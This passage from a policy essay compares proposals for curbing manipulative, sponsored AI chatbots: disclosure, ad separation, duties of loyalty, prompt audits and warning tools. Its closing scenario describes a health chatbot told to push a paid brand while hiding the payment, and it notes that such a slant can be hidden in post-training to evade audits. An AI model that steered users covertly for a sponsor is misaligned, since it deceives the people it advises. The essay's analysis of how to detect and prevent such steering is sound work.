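Rosenberg would also limit the tracking and use of emotional data, and require clear notice whenever a device monitors a person's emotional or physiological reactions. These rules target sensors, so they would matter most for headsets and voice assistants. Inspectors could check whether a device sends gaze or pulse data to the company, but they could not easily stop a text chatbot from detecting fear in what a customer writes.

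His limit on stored behavioural data addresses the persuasion profile. He argues that augmented reality platforms have to monitor where people go and what they do, but need not keep the data and should not be allowed to. A chatbot under the same rule would start each conversation without knowing which arguments had worked before.

A milder proposal, New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally require companies to delete them after two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Two years is long enough to learn what persuades someone, so the restriction on profiling matters more than the deadline. Unlike a ban on storage, the bill would let a chatbot remember details such as a user's peanut allergy.

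There is little evidence on how much either rule would achieve. Using basic personal details did little to make political persuasion more effective, but nobody has tested a profile built up over months. Enforcement would also be difficult, since a profile could be one line in a chatbot's notes recording that the user likes stories, rather than a labelled list of weaknesses in a database.

Rosenberg's most specific proposal is to outlaw "familial mirroring", in which an avatar's face is blended with the user's own features. He cites research in which people trusted an artificial face more when it included a small fraction of their own features, probably because relatives look alike. He would also ban copying a user's voice or mannerisms. A regulator could test for facial mirroring by sending in people with different faces and measuring whether the avatar came to resemble each of them. The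 ban would place almost no burden on honest companies, as long as it let people ask for an avatar in their own likeness, but it would not apply to text.

Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes banning training data that teaches models about human weaknesses. It is hard to see where such a ban would stop, since novels, court reports and psychology textbooks all describe how people fool each other. A model trained without such material would also be worse at warning users about scams. The ban would still allow training on facts, which the most persuasive political chatbots mainly relied on.

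### Announcing the sponsor

Rosenberg wants agents to announce when they are promoting something and to name the sponsor. In augmented reality, he would also require artificial spokespeople to look different from real people, and advertised objects to glow or shimmer. The user in the coffeehouse example would then see that the couple was virtual before they mentioned the car.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests that a chatbot could state a conflict of interest at the top of its message. It would do so if a reasonable person would think its ownership, finances or political incentives compromised it. A platform with funding from payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when somebody asked about small-business loans. Grok would have to remind users who asked about Elon Musk that he owns it.

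Even some opponents of heavier regulation support disclosure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, recommends in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that lawmakers require disclosure of paid content. It advises them not to ban targeted advertising or rely on warning labels to teach users about harms.

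An announcement makes the user wary but doesn't stop the feedback loop. In the bookshop experiment, a label and a warning together seemed to remove only a small part of the chatbot's effect. Rosenberg's version might work better because the chatbot itself would say "this company is paying me" while making the recommendation, whereas the shoppers saw a small tag beside a book. Researchers could test this by adding just one more group to the same experiment.

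Journalists, competitors and regulators can also use the announcement to learn who is paying and which answers to check, a benefit that such experiments don't measure. If a company doesn't disclose payments, they would need its contracts or a whistleblower to catch it, because a paid recommendation looks the same as an honest one.

### Keeping advertising out of the answer

A stricter rule would let sponsors buy space beside an answer but not influence its wording. OpenAI already promises this for ChatGPT, and Anthropic promises to carry no adverts at all. A law would require every company to do what OpenAI has promised. Rosenberg now wants to outlaw conversational advertising altogether, which would be at least as strict.

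Company promises are a weak substitute for binding rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, warns that companies can quietly drop voluntary measures that get in the way of growth.

Separating adverts from the chatbot's replies has the best experimental support of these proposals. In the bookshop experiment, putting a sponsored book first in a neutral list changed few choices, while instructing the chatbot to sell sponsored books changed many. The neutral list was not quite the same as an advert in a separate box, but the comparison suggests that the danger comes mostly from what the sponsor can make the chatbot say.

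Separation also addresses manipulation that a ban on emotional tactics would miss. A chatbot can mislead people without appealing to fear or guilt, just by choosing which true facts to mention. Separation removes the sponsor's goal, so it doesn't matter which tactics the chatbot would have used to pursue it.

The rule does not cover a shop that steers customers towards its own most profitable brand, because no advertiser pays the shop to do so. It also misses paid content that reaches a model through outside tools. A law would have to cover both, perhaps by forbidding any undisclosed commercial instruction in a chatbot that presents itself as neutral. The heating company could still openly run a sales chatbot under its own name.

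### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own because clients depend on expertise they cannot check. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) argued that many online companies are in a similar position. They keep their operations secret and encourage people to trust them, and users cannot monitor how their information is used. He proposed that these companies should owe users special duties over that information, though perhaps more limited than a doctor's. He also thought American governments could enforce these duties through privacy rules without violating the First Amendment.

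*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) extends the idea from people's data to their online experiences. In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) applied it to language models, arguing that the more exposed people are to a company's tools, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality lawmakers should demand from that company.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known critique, and its main example is Facebook. In *Symposium*, a blog post introducing the article, Khan and Pozen explain that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. A company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. They add that a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook demands it as a condition of access to a communications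 network. They also doubt that the approach would help in First Amendment cases. Their deepest worry is that calling such companies fiduciaries would make lawmakers complacent about market dominance and surveillance, which they consider the real source of the harm.

Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the supposed conflict between users and shareholders is routine. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock owe duties to investors when they act as investment advisers, while their directors owe duties to shareholders. The directors must pursue profit within the law, which includes the company's duties to its clients. Tuch also points out that the law usually imposes a fiduciary duty because one party is tempted to profit at another's expense, so that temptation is hardly a reason against imposing one. If the duty forced companies to change their business models, critics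 of those models might welcome it.

Tuch is more convincing on company law, but Khan and Pozen are right that a duty means little if the company's whole income depends on breaking it. One of their objections is weaker for chatbots than it was for Facebook, because chatbots do give individual advice on health, money and relationships, and need personal details to do it well. Erickson bases the duty on this resemblance to an adviser.

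Lange turns loyalty into a procedure. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Neutralising a conflict means keeping it from shaping decisions that affect users. This might involve separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour, bringing in independent reviewers and recording the reasons for each decision. Lange doubts that these measures will be enough for commercial assistants at present, because the systems are often trained partly to increase engagement. A financial adviser's commission, by contrast, is at least separate from the advice.

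A duty of loyalty can be breached without causing injury. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she owns breaches it even if the investment makes a profit. If the duty applied to chatbots, a regulator would not have to prove the hardest parts of a case under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which are that the chatbot changed a decision and that the decision caused significant harm. The company's sponsorship contract or staff bonus scheme could be enough to prove a breach. Lange, however, presents the duty as an addition to regulation and a standard for how companies organise themselves, not as a ground for individual lawsuits.

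Lange applies the duty where people return to a system over time and come to rely on it. That includes companions, as well as a general assistant that somebody has used for months and given personal information. A shopper who talks to a bookshop's chatbot once might not have this protection.

Some campaigners prefer a duty of care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harm but does not directly address conflicts of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose one for children, with safety tests and published results. New Jersey's A5607 would go further and make chatbot companies liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. Both proposals would help a child whom a companion chatbot drove to self-harm, but would do less for a man who paid too much for a boiler. Lawsuits may also come too late. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October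 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to remain in use under licence.

### Audits with access to prompts and logs

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to inspect the company. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that social media companies began letting outside researchers see internal data around 2017. American law did not require this, so the companies could withdraw access whenever they liked. Belli wants chatbot regulators to learn from that experience.

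According to Lange, a serious review would need reviewers who have no commercial tie to the company, can see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and can publish what they find. To catch a predatory agent, they would also need its system prompts and a list of everyone who pays for recommendations.

An auditor with access to the prompt can ask a chatbot the same questions with and without a sponsor's instruction, a fair comparison that no outsider can make. The comparison is needed because a health chatbot that often recommends one brand of tablets may do so simply because the brand is good. Suppose the chatbot names the brand first in 20% of answers without the instruction. If the instruction raises this to 60%, about 20 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect the effect by ordinary statistical standards. If it raises the share only to 30%, the auditor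 would need about 290 of each. Software can easily run that many tests, but a person would find it slow to detect such a subtle slant by hand.

A company could get round this by building the slant into the model through post-training, which leaves nothing in the prompt to remove. The auditor would then need either the training data or an earlier version of the model for comparison.

Logs would help trace recommendations that pass through several systems. Marchal and colleagues propose that when one AI agent queries another, both record the exact question, its purpose, the data returned and how the answering agent weighed its sources, in a form nobody can alter later. If a shopping tool inserted a sponsored product into an assistant's answer, the record could show where it came from. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the system would be hard to run at scale, and that records of who produced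 what could be used for surveillance.

Real conversations are even more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about illnesses and affairs. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by using test accounts, and should see users' own chats only with permission or with identities removed. An audit does not stop chatbots from steering people in the meantime, but a company that expects one has a reason to obey the other rules.

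### Protective tools and education

Another approach is to give users their own AI, which could read a conversation as it happens and warn of pressure or one-sided advice. Marchal and colleagues suggest a related "verifier" agent that examines the records when two trusted agents disagree. They also want interfaces to show how well supported a claim is, so that a scientific consensus looks different from a summary of blogs. They report no trial of either design.

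The closest evidence on warning tools comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which a second AI undid the first one's persuasion. But the researchers had already told people that the first AI had misled them. A warning tool would have to detect without being told that an AI was misleading someone, and Google DeepMind's AI judge often disagreed with human reviewers about difficult cases.

False alarms would be a problem even for a much better detector. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and the tool catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 59 alarms, of which about 50 would be false, and most people would soon switch it off. Marchal and colleagues note a similar difficulty with detailed explanations, which users may ignore or take as a reason to rely on the system more.

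A tool that looked for missing options might be more useful than one that looked for manipulative tactics. It could search independently using the user's original question and point out, for example, that another shop sells the same thing for less, all without a theory of manipulation. But it would need to come from a company that doesn't share the chatbot's sponsors, and the user would have to let it read the conversation.

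Education has the widest support, perhaps because it restricts nobody. Coeckelbergh wants schools to teach people to draw on varied sources, including scientific ones, and to think about how they form beliefs, instead of focusing on digital skills. He concedes that this may not work for people in echo chambers, who have learned to distrust every outside source. He also thinks education will succeed only alongside regulation of powerful companies and wider social reform. Marchal and colleagues would make AI literacy as basic a goal as reading. They would also fund librarians, journalists and academics, and maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of knowledge that people have checked.

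Knowing more about AI has not reliably protected people in experiments, and it cannot reveal whether a chatbot has a secret sponsor. Lessons might help more if they taught a few habits, such as asking for a table of options, checking one independent source and waiting a day before buying anything expensive. These habits work even when people don't know whether a chatbot is sponsored. No trial described here shows how long people keep using them.

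### Models that anyone can run

No company can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, so safeguards in ChatGPT or Gemini will not stop a determined manipulator.

This objection is strongest against rules for model makers, but most of the proposals above bind the business that uses the model. Lange, for example, assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. A company that sells supplements through an open model still has to take payments and deliver bottles, so investigators can trace the payments. An anonymous political campaign sells nothing and may operate from abroad, so it is much harder to reach.

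Lange leaves aside models that people run on their own computers. Users normally write the instructions for these models themselves, so there may be no hidden deployer unless somebody trained a slant into the model before releasing it.

### Would the rules be paternalistic?

A broad ban would block some persuasion that helps people. A smoker may want a chatbot that pushes him to quit, reads his excuses and tries again. Banning feedback loops or emotional appeals regardless of their purpose would take that chatbot away.

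A different worry about loyalty is that a chatbot obliged to serve people's best interests would start deciding what those interests are. Erickson considers a user who asks for the best vape. A loyal chatbot could answer and mention the risks, as a good adviser would, and refuse only in egregious cases. Erickson admits that it is hard to decide when a chatbot should refuse, and that this depends on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects other people.

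Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, is more suspicious of benevolent steering. He argues that if AI nudged people across most of life, by arranging options to favour better choices, a few designers' ideas about good choices would shape millions of decisions, and people would stop learning from making their own. He calls this "a kind of soft totalitarianism", though defenders of nudges say they leave people free. He would rather have AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to the user. Cass Sunstein, the defender of nudges he criticises most, also holds that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation.

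That agreement supports the least paternalistic rules. Requiring a company to reveal its goal, or forbidding it to sell influence over advice that it presents as neutral, restricts the company but leaves customers free to buy whatever they like. The smoker can keep his chatbot because he knows and shares its aim. One drawback of openness is that an assistant that hid its aim might persuade more people to get a useful vaccination.

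### A health chatbot with a sponsor

Suppose a woman has used the same free health chatbot for months and asks it what might help her sleep. A manufacturer pays the chatbot's operator $10 for every bottle of its magnesium tablets that users buy. The system prompt instructs the model to favour this brand, use only accurate facts and never mention the payment. The chatbot describes real studies of magnesium and sleep, then recommends the brand, which costs $32, without mentioning that a pharmacy sells the same dose for $8. The chatbot communicates by text, stores no record of what persuades her and gives everyone the same advice.

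The table assumes that the operator obeys each rule, and that the rule is the only one in force.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on optimised feedback loops | Misses it | The sales instruction is fixed |
| Limits on emotional profiling and stored behaviour | Misses it | The chatbot needs neither |
| Ban on copying a face or voice | Misses it | It has no face or voice |
| Ban on training data about human weaknesses | Misses it | It persuades with facts about magnesium |
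| Announcing the sponsor | Reveals it | She learns of the payment but still hears the pitch |
| Advertising kept out of the answer | Stops it | The manufacturer can't pay for the recommendation |
| Duty of loyalty | Stops it in Lange's version, may only reveal it in Erickson's | Lange requires the operator to remove the conflict if it can, while Erickson also accepts disclosure |
| Duty of care or liability for injury | Probably misses it | She loses $24 and suffers no injury |
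| Independent audit | Reveals it | The auditor finds the instruction and the payments, perhaps months later |
| AI warning tool | Misses it if it looks for pressure, may reveal the cheaper tablets if it compares products | Every statement is true and calm |
| Education | Mostly misses it | She may check the price, but can't learn of the payment |

If the operator owned the tablet brand, no advertiser would be paying it, so a rule covering only paid advertising would not apply. A duty of loyalty still would, because the operator would still profit from advice that costs her an extra $24. If the chatbot tested different pitches on its users and kept the ones that sold the most tablets, a ban on optimised persuasion would stop the testing but leave the original sales instruction in place.
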